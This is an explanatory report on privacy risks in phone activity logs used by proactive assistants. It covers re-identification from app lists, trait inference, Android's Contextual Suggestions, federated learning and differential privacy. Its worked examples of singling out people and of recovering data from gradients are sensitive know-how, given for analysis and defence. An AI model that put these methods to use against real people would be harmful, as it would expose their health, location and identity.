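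Tang and colleagues compared real and synthetic data for training a model to judge whether a computer user needed help at a given moment. A small Llama model was right 57.3% of the time without this training, 62.1% after training on 741 synthetic examples and 74.0% after training on 741 real ones. The synthetic examples produced less than a third as much improvement as the real ones. Some of the real data's advantage may come from testing the model on later moments from the same people who supplied the real training data.

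The synthetic users also had unrealistic timing. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between one use of an AI assistant and the next, and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Perfectly regular use scores −1, use at random moments scores about 0, and use in dense clusters with long pauses approaches 1. The real users scored 0.787. A language model that decided when a simulated user would turn to the assistant scored 0.166, even though it chose from the same moments, which is a serious fault in software that has to judge when to offer help.

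The most ambitious attempt is *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), by Xuan, Wu and colleagues at Lehigh University. They drew 1,000 personas from a set built on US census statistics, so none came from anyone's log. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each persona. At points during the week, an assistant offered to do something, and the simulated user accepted or rejected the offer and explained why. This produced about 100,000 training examples for a model small enough to run on a phone.

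The small model's decisions to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes 14.0% of the time before training and 81.7% after. Further adjustment to each simulated user's feedback raised this to 87.5%. The 14.0% is suspiciously low. Each decision was a yes or a no, so an assistant that always did the opposite of the untrained one would have scored 86%, unless many of the untrained model's answers were unusable and counted as errors. The improvement from 14.0% is therefore a poor measure of how much judgement the model acquired.

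GPT-4.1 wrote the training data and also simulated the users in this test. When other models simulated the users, the trained assistant's score fell to 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The assistant had apparently learned to predict when GPT-4.1's simulated users want to be interrupted, and the other models' simulated users responded differently.

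The simulated lives also differed from real ones. Work and productivity made up 24.0% of the personas' activities, compared with 6.5% for similar people in the American Time Use Survey, while travel made up 8.0%, compared with 17.4%. Results improved sharply as the number of personas rose from 10 to 100, then levelled off or fell slightly by 1,000.

Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 people short illustrated scenes with two possible responses from an assistant. Participants chose the personalised response over the unpersonalised one in 62% of comparisons, a modest preference. The scenes came from invented lives rather than the participants' own, and the result does not show how an assistant trained on real logs would have done. The researchers do not regard simulation as a substitute for real users.

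Simulation could still reduce the number of volunteers a developer needs. It could teach an assistant general behavior, such as asking before spending money. In Xuan and colleagues' design, the phone then adapts to its owner by storing a compact summary of her feedback. But an assistant can't learn from simulation that our schoolteacher orders soup on Thursdays after the clinic. It can learn that only from her own log or by asking her.

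## How few apps it takes to single out a person

Deleting names from a log protects people only if several of them still have similar records. Researchers test this by measuring uniqueness, the share of people in a dataset whom a given set of facts singles out. If our schoolteacher is the only person in a dataset who uses a certain four apps, anyone who knows she uses them can find her record and read the rest of it. Among 95 people, as in FingerTip, a few facts from a user profile are usually enough to single someone out. Two research groups tested how often app names alone would do so in much larger datasets.

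### A battery app's records of 54,893 people

In *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (2015), Achara, Acs and Castelluccia used records from Carat, a research app that diagnosed battery drain on Android phones. Between March and October 2013, Carat recorded which apps were running each time the battery level changed. Achara and colleagues merged each user's readings into one list, which they treated as the apps installed on that phone. They left out system apps, which everyone has. The lists averaged 42 apps, and more than half of the 92,210 apps appeared on only one person's list.

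Of the complete app lists, 98.93% were unique. An attacker would rarely know someone's complete list, so the researchers also measured smaller sets. Two apps were enough to single someone out in 75% of cases, four in about 95% and six in 99%.

The Carat team replaced every app's name with a code before sharing the data, but this does little to prevent matching. The same app gets the same code on every list, and anyone who knows the app's name and the coding method can work out its code.

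### Sony's records of 3.5 million people

In *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior*, Sekara, Mones and Jonsson (2018) studied a far larger group, 3,556,083 users of Sony phones, over the 12 months from February 2016. The data show which apps from Google's store each person used at least once in each month, but not the times or durations of use. They call this list an app fingerprint, and it averaged 76 apps over the year.

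To measure uniqueness, the researchers picked 10,000 people at random, drew a few apps from each person's fingerprint, and checked whether anyone else in the dataset had used all of those apps. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. Four apps drawn at random singled out 21.8% of people, and the whole fingerprint singled out 99.7%.

They then chose the apps more efficiently, starting with the one that had the fewest users. A few apps have millions of users and most have hardly any, so a person's rarest apps are the most identifying. Four apps chosen this way singled out 91.2% of people.

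The paper's abstract describes the rarest-app method as a simple strategy based on public information, but only some of the information it needs is public. Google Play's download counts show an attacker which of a person's known apps are rare, but not which rare apps she has. The journal version, *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021), treats the random draw as a baseline and the rarest-app method as an upper bound, and calls both unrealistic. Someone who glimpses the schoolteacher's home screen would probably do better than the random draw and worse than the rarest-app method.

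Sony collected the data as part of its general usage statistics. The researchers count users' acceptance of Sony's terms of service and privacy policy as written consent, but this is closer to notice than to consent. They have also published the coded fingerprints of 20,000 of these users.

### Fingerprints change with time

People keep trying new apps and dropping old ones. Sekara and colleagues compared each person's apps from one month to the next and found that these fingerprints changed at a roughly constant average rate, although the number of apps people used stayed about the same. An attacker with last year's list of the schoolteacher's apps may therefore fail to match it to this year's log.

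A year's record is more identifying than a month's, because people use about 23 apps in a month and 76 in a year. A developer who deletes old records makes the remaining ones harder to match to a person.

Sekara and colleagues also found that five randomly chosen apps singled out more people in June, July and August than in other months. The difference was 4.1 percentage points, or about 145,000 people in this dataset. They attribute it to holidays, when people turn to travel, weather, sports and fitness apps. A company that tests its data for uniqueness in February may underestimate the risk in July.

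### Why one figure is 95% and the other 21.8%

Both figures describe four apps, and three differences between the studies could explain the gap.

| | Achara and colleagues | Sekara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54,893 | 3,556,083 |
| Period | 7 months | 12 months |
| Apps recorded | running, treated as installed | used at least once |
| Average apps per person | 42 | 76 |
| Four apps, every distinct set counted once | about 95% | – |
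| Four apps, drawn at random from each person | – | 21.8% |
| Four rarest apps of each person | – | 91.2% |
| Complete record | 98.93% | 99.7% |

Dataset size partly determines how many people a few apps can single out, since a larger crowd is more likely to contain someone with the same apps. When Sekara and colleagues cut their data down to a million people, five random apps singled out 45.9% of them, compared with 32.1% in the full dataset. The rarest-app method depended much less on size, singling out 96.6% of people in the smaller dataset and 92.7% in the full one.

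The difference between installed and used apps probably matters less than it seems to. A list of installed apps would include some that the owner never opens, which could make the list more distinctive. But Carat recorded running apps, so it would have missed many of these.

The largest difference is in how the groups picked the four apps. Suppose three people all have a messaging app and a map app, and one of them also has a knitting app. Their phones contain three different pairs of apps, and the two pairs that include the knitting app are unique to one person, so 67% of pairs are unique. Choosing a person first, and then a random pair from that person's phone, gives an average of 22%, because the person with the knitting app is singled out two times in three and the other two people never are.

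Achara and colleagues estimated how many sets of apps are unique, while Sekara and colleagues picked people first and then apps from each person's list. When Achara and colleagues tried the person-first method on their own data, uniqueness fell by up to 50 percentage points for small sets of apps. They prefer to count sets because they assume that an attacker is equally likely to know any set, but this gives great weight to people with long lists. The longest list in their data had 541 apps, which make about 3.5 billion sets of four, while a list of average length makes 111,930. Their 95% figure therefore describes sets of apps and overstates the risk to a typical person whose friends know only her ordinary apps.

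### How much each app gives away

Information theory offers a way to compare apps. One bit of information halves the number of people a record could belong to. To single out one person among N, an attacker needs log₂ N bits, which for Sony's dataset is

log₂ 3,556,083 ≈ 21.8 bits

Learning that someone uses an app that a share p of people use provides

I = −log₂ p

Knowing that someone uses an app that half of all people use gives one bit of identifying information, and an app that one person in a thousand uses gives about ten. Here are some of the schoolteacher's apps, with invented figures for the share of people who use each.

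| App | Share who use it | Bits | People left of 3,556,083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 80% | 0.3 | 2,844,866 |
| Food delivery | 20% | 2.3 | 711,217 |
| Job search | 5% | 4.3 | 177,804 |
| Health insurance | 2% | 5.6 | 71,122 |
| Her clinic's booking app | 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 | 71 |

The first four apps together provide 12.6 bits, which narrows the match to about 570 people. The clinic's app provides more bits than those four combined. All five provide 28.2 bits, more than the 21.8 needed to single out one person.

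Adding bits in this way assumes that people choose each app independently, which they don't. If everyone with the clinic's app also had the insurance app, the insurance app would add no information. Achara and colleagues rejected this method of estimating uniqueness among all Android users because their data were too limited to show which apps go together.

By the same arithmetic, a larger group offers little protection to someone with unusual apps. Singling out one person in a billion takes about 30 bits, only eight more than in Sony's dataset. One more app, used by one person in 280, would make up the difference. Sekara and colleagues estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that a person's five rarest apps would still single out 75% to 80% of people in a group of 35 million.

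Such extrapolations can be very inaccurate. Achara and colleagues tested theirs on the phone-mast records of a million people. When they fitted the curve to at most 50,000 of them, its predictions for larger groups were off by as much as 60 percentage points. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, have since proposed a model that uses small experiments to forecast how many people such techniques would correctly identify in a whole population.

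### From a unique record to a name

A unique record of app use still has no name attached. To link it to a particular person, an attacker needs to know from another source some of the apps that person uses. Uniqueness measures how many apps would be enough to pick out the record, but not how easily an attacker could learn them.

A second gap is that a record unique in a sample may not be unique in the population, so the attacker may have found a stranger who happens to use the same apps. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) accepts both points but finds them less reassuring than they sound. If the attacker knows that a person is in the dataset, and knows facts about her that match only one record, that record is hers.

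Many apps contain code from an advertising company, which can therefore learn that several apps are on the same phone. Achara and colleagues describe how such a company could use those few apps to find the person's full list of apps in a dataset that Twitter, for example, had shared without names. If one of the apps also has the person's email address, the company could attach it to the list.

An attacker can learn something about a person without working out which record is theirs. Suppose a colleague knows four of the apps on a woman's phone, and twelve records in the dataset, one of them hers, include those four. If all twelve also include a diabetes app, the colleague learns that she has it.

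The way a person uses apps can identify them, as a list of their apps can. Shaw, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral consistency in the digital age*, trained a model on six days of phone use from each of 780 people, then tested it on other days with the names removed. From the time spent in each app, it picked the right person 38.5% of the time, compared with 0.13% for a random guess. The right person was among its first ten candidates 75.3% of the time. So a company that holds named logs of phone use could often narrow an anonymous log down to a short list of people, as Schmitt and colleagues also found with the one sec data.

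Language models have made it easier to find an anonymous person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers gave AI agents an anonymous online profile, and the agents searched the web, listed candidates and weighed the evidence for each without human help. The profiles consisted of people's own writing, which a list of apps doesn't include. The typed intentions in FingerTip and the typed text in Act2Intention are more like those profiles.

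### Guessing sex, age and income

An attacker may already know who someone is and want to learn more about her. For example, an insurer or advertiser could use a customer's app list to help infer whether she has children or is short of money.

A small early study by Seneviratne and colleagues (2015) predicted sex from installed apps with 69.8% accuracy for 174 people. Malmi and Weber's *You Are What Apps You Use* (2016) used lists of the apps that 3,760 Americans had each used in a month. They balanced the groups so that random guessing would be right half the time.

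| Trait | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Male or female | 82.3% |
| Aged 18–32 or older | 77.1% |
| White or non-white | 72.7% |
| Married or single | 72.5% |
| Any children | 63.5% |
| Household income above $40,000 | 60.3% |

Some apps reveal what you would expect about their users. Women made up 97% of the users of one period tracker, and single people made up 98% of the users of the dating app OkCupid. A job-search app was among the best signs of a lower income, so the model might have underestimated our schoolteacher's income.

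Malmi and Weber also replaced each person's list of apps with the number used in each of 48 store categories, and accuracy in predicting sex fell only to 74.6%. When they instead kept only the 125 most common apps, it fell to 73.6%. Both changes remove the rare apps that single people out, so a developer who made them would make re-identification much harder but could still guess a good deal about each person.

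The largest recent test comes from China. In *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Alipay, a payment app that hosts thousands of smaller programs, called mini-apps, for things like taxis and electricity bills. They predicted seven traits of about 219,000 users from which mini-apps those users had opened and which buttons they had pressed. They trained the model on only 200 people, to imitate an employee who had found those people's details in a leaked database. Several of the researchers work for Ant Group, Alipay's owner.

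The model was right 65.2% of the time on average, or 61.1% with only the history of mini-apps opened. Cai and colleagues compare this with random guessing, which would score about 44% because some traits had three or four possible answers. A stricter baseline is to always give the most common answer for each trait, which would score about 55% and cut the model's advantage roughly in half. Only 21% of the participants owned a vehicle, for example, so answering "no" every time would be right for 79% of them.

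The average doesn't show how accurate the model's most confident predictions are, and these are the most useful to an attacker. Cai and colleagues adjusted the model so that its confidence matched how often it was right, then kept only the predictions with at least 90% confidence. These covered 16.1% of the records, and 95.5% of these predictions were correct. An employee could act on them and ignore the rest, and in an app with more than a billion users, even a small share is many people.

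Alipay invited 38,351,206 people to share their history of mini-apps opened for the research, and 288,895 agreed, fewer than one in a hundred. Many of the others probably never read the invitation. But Alipay's servers receive the same history from everyone, because the mini-apps can't work without it, and Alipay's privacy policy did not mention collecting it. Of the 31 apps of this kind that Cai and colleagues checked, only WeChat's policy mentioned this history.

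### Health and drug use

Detecting illness from phone logs is harder than singling out a person. Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms*, logged the location and app use of 217 people in the Netherlands, half of whom had symptoms, for up to 43 days. They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen person with symptoms above one without, where 0.5 is chance. A model using only age, sex and education scored 0.51, and the best model using phone data scored 0.60. The only measure useful in every run was the number of trips a person made, which comes from location rather than app use.

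Beikzadeh, Holloway and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Substance Use and High-Risk Sexual Behavior*, had more success in a study of 82 young people from sexual and gender minorities in the United States. Their best models scored 0.83 for detecting methamphetamine use and 0.69 for detecting six or more sexual partners, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. What participants typed was the most informative data, but both behaviors were also linked to dating app use. All participants had recently used drugs or alcohol and met partners through dating apps, so the scores may not hold for other people.

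### Inference by language models

The methods so far need training data from people whose traits are already known, but a general language model can guess these traits without such data. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), researchers showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only the advertisements a person had seen. It got the person's sex right 59% of the time, modestly better than a coin toss, and employment status 48% of the time, more than twice the rate for random guessing.

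Domain names, such as a clinic's web address, are closer to app names because they identify a service without showing what the person did there. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), a later Gemini model inferred traits from the domains visited in a week. It did best on demographic facts and occupation, and it inferred more from longer records. The users were invented personas, so real people's traits may be harder to infer.

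For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 Americans to install an app that sent their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos to two of Meta's open Llama models. The models made five guesses about each participant. Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, were right 24.4% of the time about people's sex and age group. The comparison favours the language models, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while Radway's system chose which guesses to show and prioritised those likely to be right. Some of its guesses were also vague enough to fit many people, such as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. On the other hand,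 the models were well behind the best available in 2026 and had access to only a small part of the data on each phone.

About a quarter of the guesses concerned "the user or someone close to them", so they exposed bystanders as well. One model inferred a possible pregnancy from a calendar entry containing a name and the word "ultrasound".

Radway and colleagues did not collect app-use logs. Act2Intention comes closest to a test with logs. In that study, a language model wrote a persona from each participant's log, but nobody checked the personas against the participants' lives.

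### Clinics and night shifts

A location category protects privacy better than coordinates because it hides which clinic a person visited. Radway and colleagues cite Gravy Analytics, a company that American regulators sanctioned in 2024 for selling location data without people's consent. The data came from about a billion devices and included visits to medical offices. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of the company's location data.

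As the schoolteacher's Thursdays showed, logging the time alongside the category reveals much of what the category hides. Four hours in a "medical institution" three times a week suggests dialysis. Someone who is there from nine at night until seven in the morning, four nights a week, is probably a nurse on night shifts.

Software can also infer the category of a place from when someone is there. To work out where each participant lived, Aalbers and colleagues took the three places where the person spent the most time at night and labelled the most visited of them as home. This works for most people, but it might label the hospital as home for a nurse who always works nights.

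Category and time can also single a person out. Suppose one person in 200 is in a medical institution during any given hour, so that each known visit provides about 7.6 bits of identifying information. A colleague who remembers three afternoons when the schoolteacher left early for an appointment then has about 23 bits, more than enough to single out one person in a dataset the size of Sony's. Weekly patients would overlap with one another more often than by chance, so the colleague might need a fourth date.

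A developer could reduce both risks by merging "medical institution" with other places into one general category. The schoolteacher's assistant would still offer her soup, because it could predict the order from the time, Thursday at half past seven, without the clinic. It would fail only if her appointment moved that week.

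## Android's Contextual Suggestions, a log that stays on the phone

The FingerTip researchers and the phone maker behind *Act2Intention* copied people's logs to their own computers. Google's Contextual Suggestions, a feature of newer Android phones, learns from similar data without copying it to Google's computers. It looks for routines in a person's activity and location, then suggests the next step at the usual time or place. In Google's examples, a music app offers the playlist its user often plays during an evening workout at the gym, and on Saturdays a phone offers to play a match on the living-room television.

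### What Google promises

According to Google's help page for the feature, the activity and location data "never leaves your device" and the phone uses it only for on-device learning. The phone deletes the data after 60 days, but the owner can delete it sooner or switch off location and keep the suggestions. 9to5Google's *Android rolling out AI-powered 'Contextual suggestions' that learn from your habits* quotes a further promise from the settings screen that apps "can't see this data, but can use the predictions".

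The same screen makes an exception for owners who agree to share the data for another purpose. Android Authority's *Google may be bringing a Magic Cue-like feature to all Android devices* (2025) gives the example of a bug report, a file of technical records that a user sends to a developer when something goes wrong. Someone who sends one to get her phone fixed may not consider that it could include a record of her clinic visits.

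Sixty days cover eight or nine Thursdays, enough to learn a weekly habit and to reveal the schoolteacher's clinic visits to anyone who gets into the log. Android keeps its ordinary usage events for only a few days, so this feature creates a longer record, which can include location. Google's help page doesn't make clear whether the phone also erases learned routines when it deletes the data behind them. If the phone keeps "clinic on Thursdays" as a learned routine, deletion protects the schoolteacher less than she would expect.

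The promise also covers only this log. The feature's settings are part of Google Play services, background software that many Android apps rely on. Google says in its description of Play services that it collects certain information about a device, its software and how its owner uses it. Google could therefore learn through another route that the schoolteacher has an insurance app, without breaking its promise about Contextual Suggestions.

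### From a beta version to other makers' phones

The feature first appeared in December 2025 for some users of a Play services beta. By 14 May 2026 it had reached a Google Pixel 10 running ordinary software, according to Android Authority's *This Android feature can predict your every move* (2026). 9to5Google found it that month across the Pixel 10 series but not on older Pixels. On 26 May, Android Authority's *Android's habit-learning feature is now spreading to more non-Pixel phones* (2026) reported it on Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra and the OnePlus 15. It was missing from Samsung's mid-range Galaxy A57, probably because the learning needs a powerful chip.

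An owner who read Google's release notes from January to early June 2026 would have learned that Google turned on two theft protections by default, but would have found no mention of Contextual Suggestions.

Reporters at both outlets had the setting in May but had not yet seen a suggestion. Google had not named the model behind the feature, so outsiders could not judge how much the 60-day log improves its predictions. A playlist that someone plays at the same gym every week should be easier to predict than the varied requests in FingerTip.

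### A notice instead of a question

Both outlets report that Contextual Suggestions is on by default. According to Google's help page, the owner sees a notice with a link to the settings before she first uses the feature. Whatever its legal status, this is notice rather than consent, because the feature stays on unless she turns it off.

The notice may also come after logging has begun. The phone must record a routine before it can suggest one, so if the notice arrives just before the first suggestion, the log may already be several weeks old. People who cast video get their notice when they start casting over Wi-Fi, so it is also unclear what the phone recorded before then.

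The switch is hard to find, too. In mid-May it was under "Other", deep in the Google services menu. By the end of the month Google had moved it to "Developer features", which people who aren't developers have no reason to open.

There are arguments for turning the feature on by default. The data stays on the phone, so the owner risks less than if it went to a company. The feature also needs some weeks of history before it can do anything, and many people ignore requests. When Alipay asked users to share their mini-app history for research, fewer than one in a hundred agreed.

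But because people tend to ignore requests, few of those with a default-on feature have chosen it. Google could ask while the owner is setting up her phone, and start the log only if she agrees. She would then wait a few weeks for her first suggestion, but the delay would matter little because the feature mostly saves a few taps.

Google asks for consent first in some cases but not in others. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes the connection between the Gemini assistant and Android's form-filling feature as strictly opt-in. But Gemini gained access to phone calls, messages and WhatsApp by default in July 2025, PPC Land reported. Pixel Search, an app that comes with the Pixel 11, now has switches that stop it from using call and text-message history to improve its contact suggestions (Gangwar, 2026, *Pixel Search could soon get a Gemini-powered upgrade along with privacy improvements*).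 To keep calls and texts out of the search results as well, the owner has to revoke the app's permissions on a different page.

A feature that is already on can also start using new data with little warning. The home screen on Pixel phones suggests apps based on recent use, frequent use and "routines". In *Your Pixel Launcher may be getting a clever new way*, Schenck (2026) reports an unreleased version of the settings text that replaces "routines" with "location". He found no working code behind the change, and it may never be released. If it is, that one word could be the only sign to owners that their phones now use their location to suggest apps.

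### Private Compute Core

Those home-screen suggestions come from Android System Intelligence, which runs inside Private Compute Core, a part of Android that Google has isolated from ordinary apps. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), by Google's engineers, lists the data that features inside it can use, including app launches, location, notifications, the text on the screen and sound from the microphone. Android System Intelligence also has permission to read text messages and call logs. The phone's maker usually grants these permissions in advance.

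With this much access, Android System Intelligence could do great harm if it could also send data out, so Google did not give it permission to use the internet. *Private Compute Core Architecture* explains that this lets outsiders check Google's claims. The software's code is not public, but anyone can look up the permissions it requests and confirm that they don't include internet access.

That restriction would achieve little if the software could pass its data to another app that is online, so Android lets Android System Intelligence communicate with only a few listed components, such as those for contacts, Bluetooth and phone calls. One of them, Private Compute Services, provides a route to the internet, and Google publishes its code. Researchers can read this smaller program to see what data can leave through that route.

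Private Compute Services offers three kinds of connection:

- It downloads general AI models, the same for every user, over a channel that cannot upload.
- It looks things up in a Google database by a method called private information retrieval. The phone encrypts its request in such a way that the server can find the right item without learning which one it was.
- It sends out results for federated learning and federated analytics, in which many phones contribute to a shared model or statistic.

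Only the last of these uses the owner's data to improve Google's products. Google's *Introducing Android's Private Compute Services* (2021) adds that the service removes identifying information first. However, the studies of app lists showed that a record without a name can still be enough to single someone out.

In August 2026 Google added a feature to a test version of Android 17 that lets phone owners record what leaves Private Compute Core and download the record, according to Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026). The detailed setting runs for up to 12 hours and shows a warning that the file may contain sensitive information. The feature is useful to researchers who want to check this traffic, but it also creates another log to protect.

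It is less clear how far this applies to Contextual Suggestions. In the settings text, Google describes the feature's location only as an "encrypted space on your device", and the switch belongs to Play services, which does send data to Google. Outsiders can partly check the promise that the data never leaves the phone if the feature runs inside Private Compute Core, but owners have to trust Google if it runs elsewhere in Play services.

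Android itself enforces the isolation of Private Compute Core, so an attacker who takes control of Android can get past it. In October 2026 Google announced a stronger design. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes AISeal, a vault that runs as a separate virtual machine beneath the main operating system. An assistant inside it could search a person's messages and calendar, write a summary, and release only the finished answer. Google designed the vault to stay secure even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone. It would not stop a partner who knows the owner's PIN from reading the answers, and attacks on Microsoft's Recall, a similar log on Windows computers, have shown that the security of such a log depends heavily on details like this.

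### What a suggestion tells the app that receives it

Google promises that apps get predictions but not the owner's data. However, a prediction is also information about the owner, because it depends on her data.

Suppose the schoolteacher also goes to a gym and has never let her music app use her location. In any given evening hour, there is a 2% chance that she is at the gym. Her phone sends the app a gym-playlist prediction in 80% of the hours when she is there, and by mistake in 0.5% of the hours when she isn't. When the app receives a prediction, the chance that she is at the gym is

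(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 77%

These figures are invented, but any prediction good enough to be useful will have a similar effect. The app has learned roughly where she is without the permission Android normally requires. Because she has an account, it probably also has her name and email address. It can send the information to its company, and Google's promise about the log does not cover what the app does with this information.

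The music company could also learn from missing predictions. If the prompts come every Tuesday for two months and then stop, it could guess that she has given up the gym or is ill.

How much an app learns from a suggestion depends on what data the phone used to make it. If the phone suggests soup because a user has ordered it at half past seven on many Thursdays, the delivery company learns almost nothing, because it already has those orders on record. If the phone suggests soup only in weeks when the user has been to the clinic, the company can see that something other than the day of the week triggers the suggestion. It can't tell that the trigger is a clinic visit, though an app from the clinic's own pharmacy might. Switching off location therefore limits what other companies can learn as well as what the phone records.

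Google's engineers dealt with a version of this problem in Smart Reply, which shows suggested message replies above the keyboard. Private Compute Core itself draws the suggestions, and neither the keyboard nor the messaging app can read one until the user taps it. But the keyboard could still detect how many suggestions were showing. If that number fell from three to one when the user typed "y", the change would reveal that one suggestion began with "y" and two did not, and each further letter could reveal more. The engineers therefore made the software stop narrowing the suggestions after a few keystrokes.

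The same method would work for playlists. The system could display the suggestion and tell the music app only after the user taps it, as Google describes for Magic Cue, a more elaborate assistant on its Pixel phones. The user would then decide each time whether the app learns anything. The settings screen says that apps can "use the predictions", which suggests that they may receive them before a tap. *Private Compute Core Architecture* forbids features from passing on data that gives an app more than its permissions allow. The gym prediction does this, so Google would have to change or withhold it if it applied the rule to Contextual Suggestions.

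In December 2025, Android Authority suspected that only Google's own apps and system apps received the predictions. That would keep the predictions from other companies, but it would weaken the promise that Google doesn't receive the data, because a Google app can learn something about the data from the predictions it gets.

### Federated learning

A phone that learns only from its owner can pick up her habits but not patterns common to many people. Federated learning trains one model on many people's data. Google has used it for years in Gboard, its Android keyboard. Nothing here implies that Contextual Suggestions uses it, since that feature's data isn't shared, according to Google's help page.

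In its original form, one round of training works like this:

1. The server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone runs the model on its owner's data and compares the predictions with what she actually did.
3. The phone calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each of the model's settings to reduce the errors.
4. The phone sends the gradient to the server and keeps the data.
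5. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

In symbols, the server updates the model's settings w with the gradients g₁ to gₙ from n phones:

w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each step. After many rounds, the model has learned from everyone's data without the server ever holding any of it.

Keeping the log on the phone protects people from a company that would otherwise hold a central copy, and from hackers who might steal that copy. Gradients sent to the server can still reveal some of the data, because they are calculated from it.

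A very small model shows why. Suppose it predicts whether the schoolteacher will order food from two facts, the hour (x₁) and whether she has visited a clinic that day (x₂, which is 1 for yes). Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where b is a constant that the model also learns, and its error is the prediction minus the right answer. With the usual squared-error measure, the gradient has three parts:

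error × x₁, error × x₂, error

If her phone sends −7.8, −0.4 and −0.4, the server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 19.5 and 1, which mean that she used her phone at 7:30 p.m. after visiting a clinic. The server knows the model, so it can also work out the prediction, 0.6, and subtract the error, −0.4, to get 1, which means that she ordered food.

Real models have millions of settings, and a phone usually mixes many records into one gradient, which for years gave some protection. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100 records, even when the attacker controlled the model. The paper's attack borrows a technique from codes that repair damaged data. The technique finds an item that stands alone and subtracts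 it from every mixture that contains it, which exposes the next one. The attack recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 when the attacker only watched honest training, and more than 90% from batches of several hundred when the attacker tampered with the model.

They also tested the attack on data in tables, which resembles an activity log more than photographs do. The attack assumes that each phone sends the gradient from a single training step, and a phone that trains for several steps before reporting is harder to attack. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe another attack in which a dishonest server recovers individual records from large batches without altering the model's structure. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes other attacks that combine evidence from several rounds or recover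 text from language models.

The standard defence is secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of many phones' gradients. Suppose the schoolteacher's phone has the number −0.4 and a stranger's has 0.3. The two phones agree on a random number, say 57.2, which the server doesn't know. Hers adds it and sends 56.8. The stranger's subtracts it and sends −56.9. The server can't work out either phone's original number, but the two it receives add up to −0.1, the correct total.

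Private Compute Services uses secure aggregation over groups that may number in the thousands. Group size matters because a sum of gradients from 100 phones looks much like one gradient from a batch of 100 records, which the new attacks can separate into individual records. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from memorising something that only one person typed.

### Differential privacy

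Differential privacy deals with what a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, gives away about one person. It adds random noise, so that the result would look much the same whether or not that person's data had gone into it. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition. A randomised procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for any set of results S,

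P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

P stands for probability, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε is 0, both datasets give every result with the same probability, so the result reveals nothing about the entry but is also useless. As ε grows, the probabilities may differ more. Many systems use a looser version with a second number, δ (delta), a small amount by which the probabilities may exceed the limit.

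Seeing the result can change the odds of someone's guess about a person by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds even for an attacker who knows all the other entries, which is why researchers prefer this guarantee to removing names. The protection depends on what counts as an entry. If an entry is one row of a log, the guarantee hides one visit to a clinic but not eight. User-level privacy is stronger because it treats everything from one person as a single entry.

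Randomised response is one method that shows how the noise works. Suppose a developer wants to know how many people opened a health insurance app this week. Each phone simulates a coin flip and reports the truth if it gets heads. Otherwise it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whether or not the person opened the app.

A phone whose owner opened the app reports "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A phone whose owner didn't reports "yes" with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The ratio is the same for a "no".

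Suppose 2% of people use such an app. If the schoolteacher's phone reports "yes", the odds that she uses it triple from 2:98 to 6:98, so the chance rises from 2% to 5.8%. She can plausibly deny it, because most phones that report "yes" belong to people who never opened the app.

The developer can still estimate the total. If 200 out of 10,000 people opened the app, the developer should expect 150 "yes" reports from people who opened it and 2,450 from people who didn't, or 2,600 in all. Doubling that and subtracting 5,000 gives 200. The coin flips make this estimate uncertain by about 87 people either way, which is a large error for a total of 200. With a million phones and the same share of people opening the app, the estimate would be 20,000, give or take about 870, so the method suits companies with very many users.

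In this example the phone adds the noise before it reports anything, so the owner doesn't have to trust the company. Google, Apple and Microsoft collect some usage statistics with this local form of differential privacy, according to *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026). In the central form, a trusted party adds up the true answers and then adds noise to the total. At the same ε, this noise would typically shift the total by one or two people instead of 87, but somebody has to hold the true answers.

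The protection weakens if the developer keeps asking. If the schoolteacher's phone answers the insurance question every week for eight weeks with fresh coin flips, it will typically report six "yes" answers and two "no" answers. Each "yes" triples the odds that she uses the app and each "no" cuts them to a third, so the odds rise by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 and the probability goes from 2% to about 62%. The total ε may therefore be large by the end of the year, even if a company advertises a small ε for each report.

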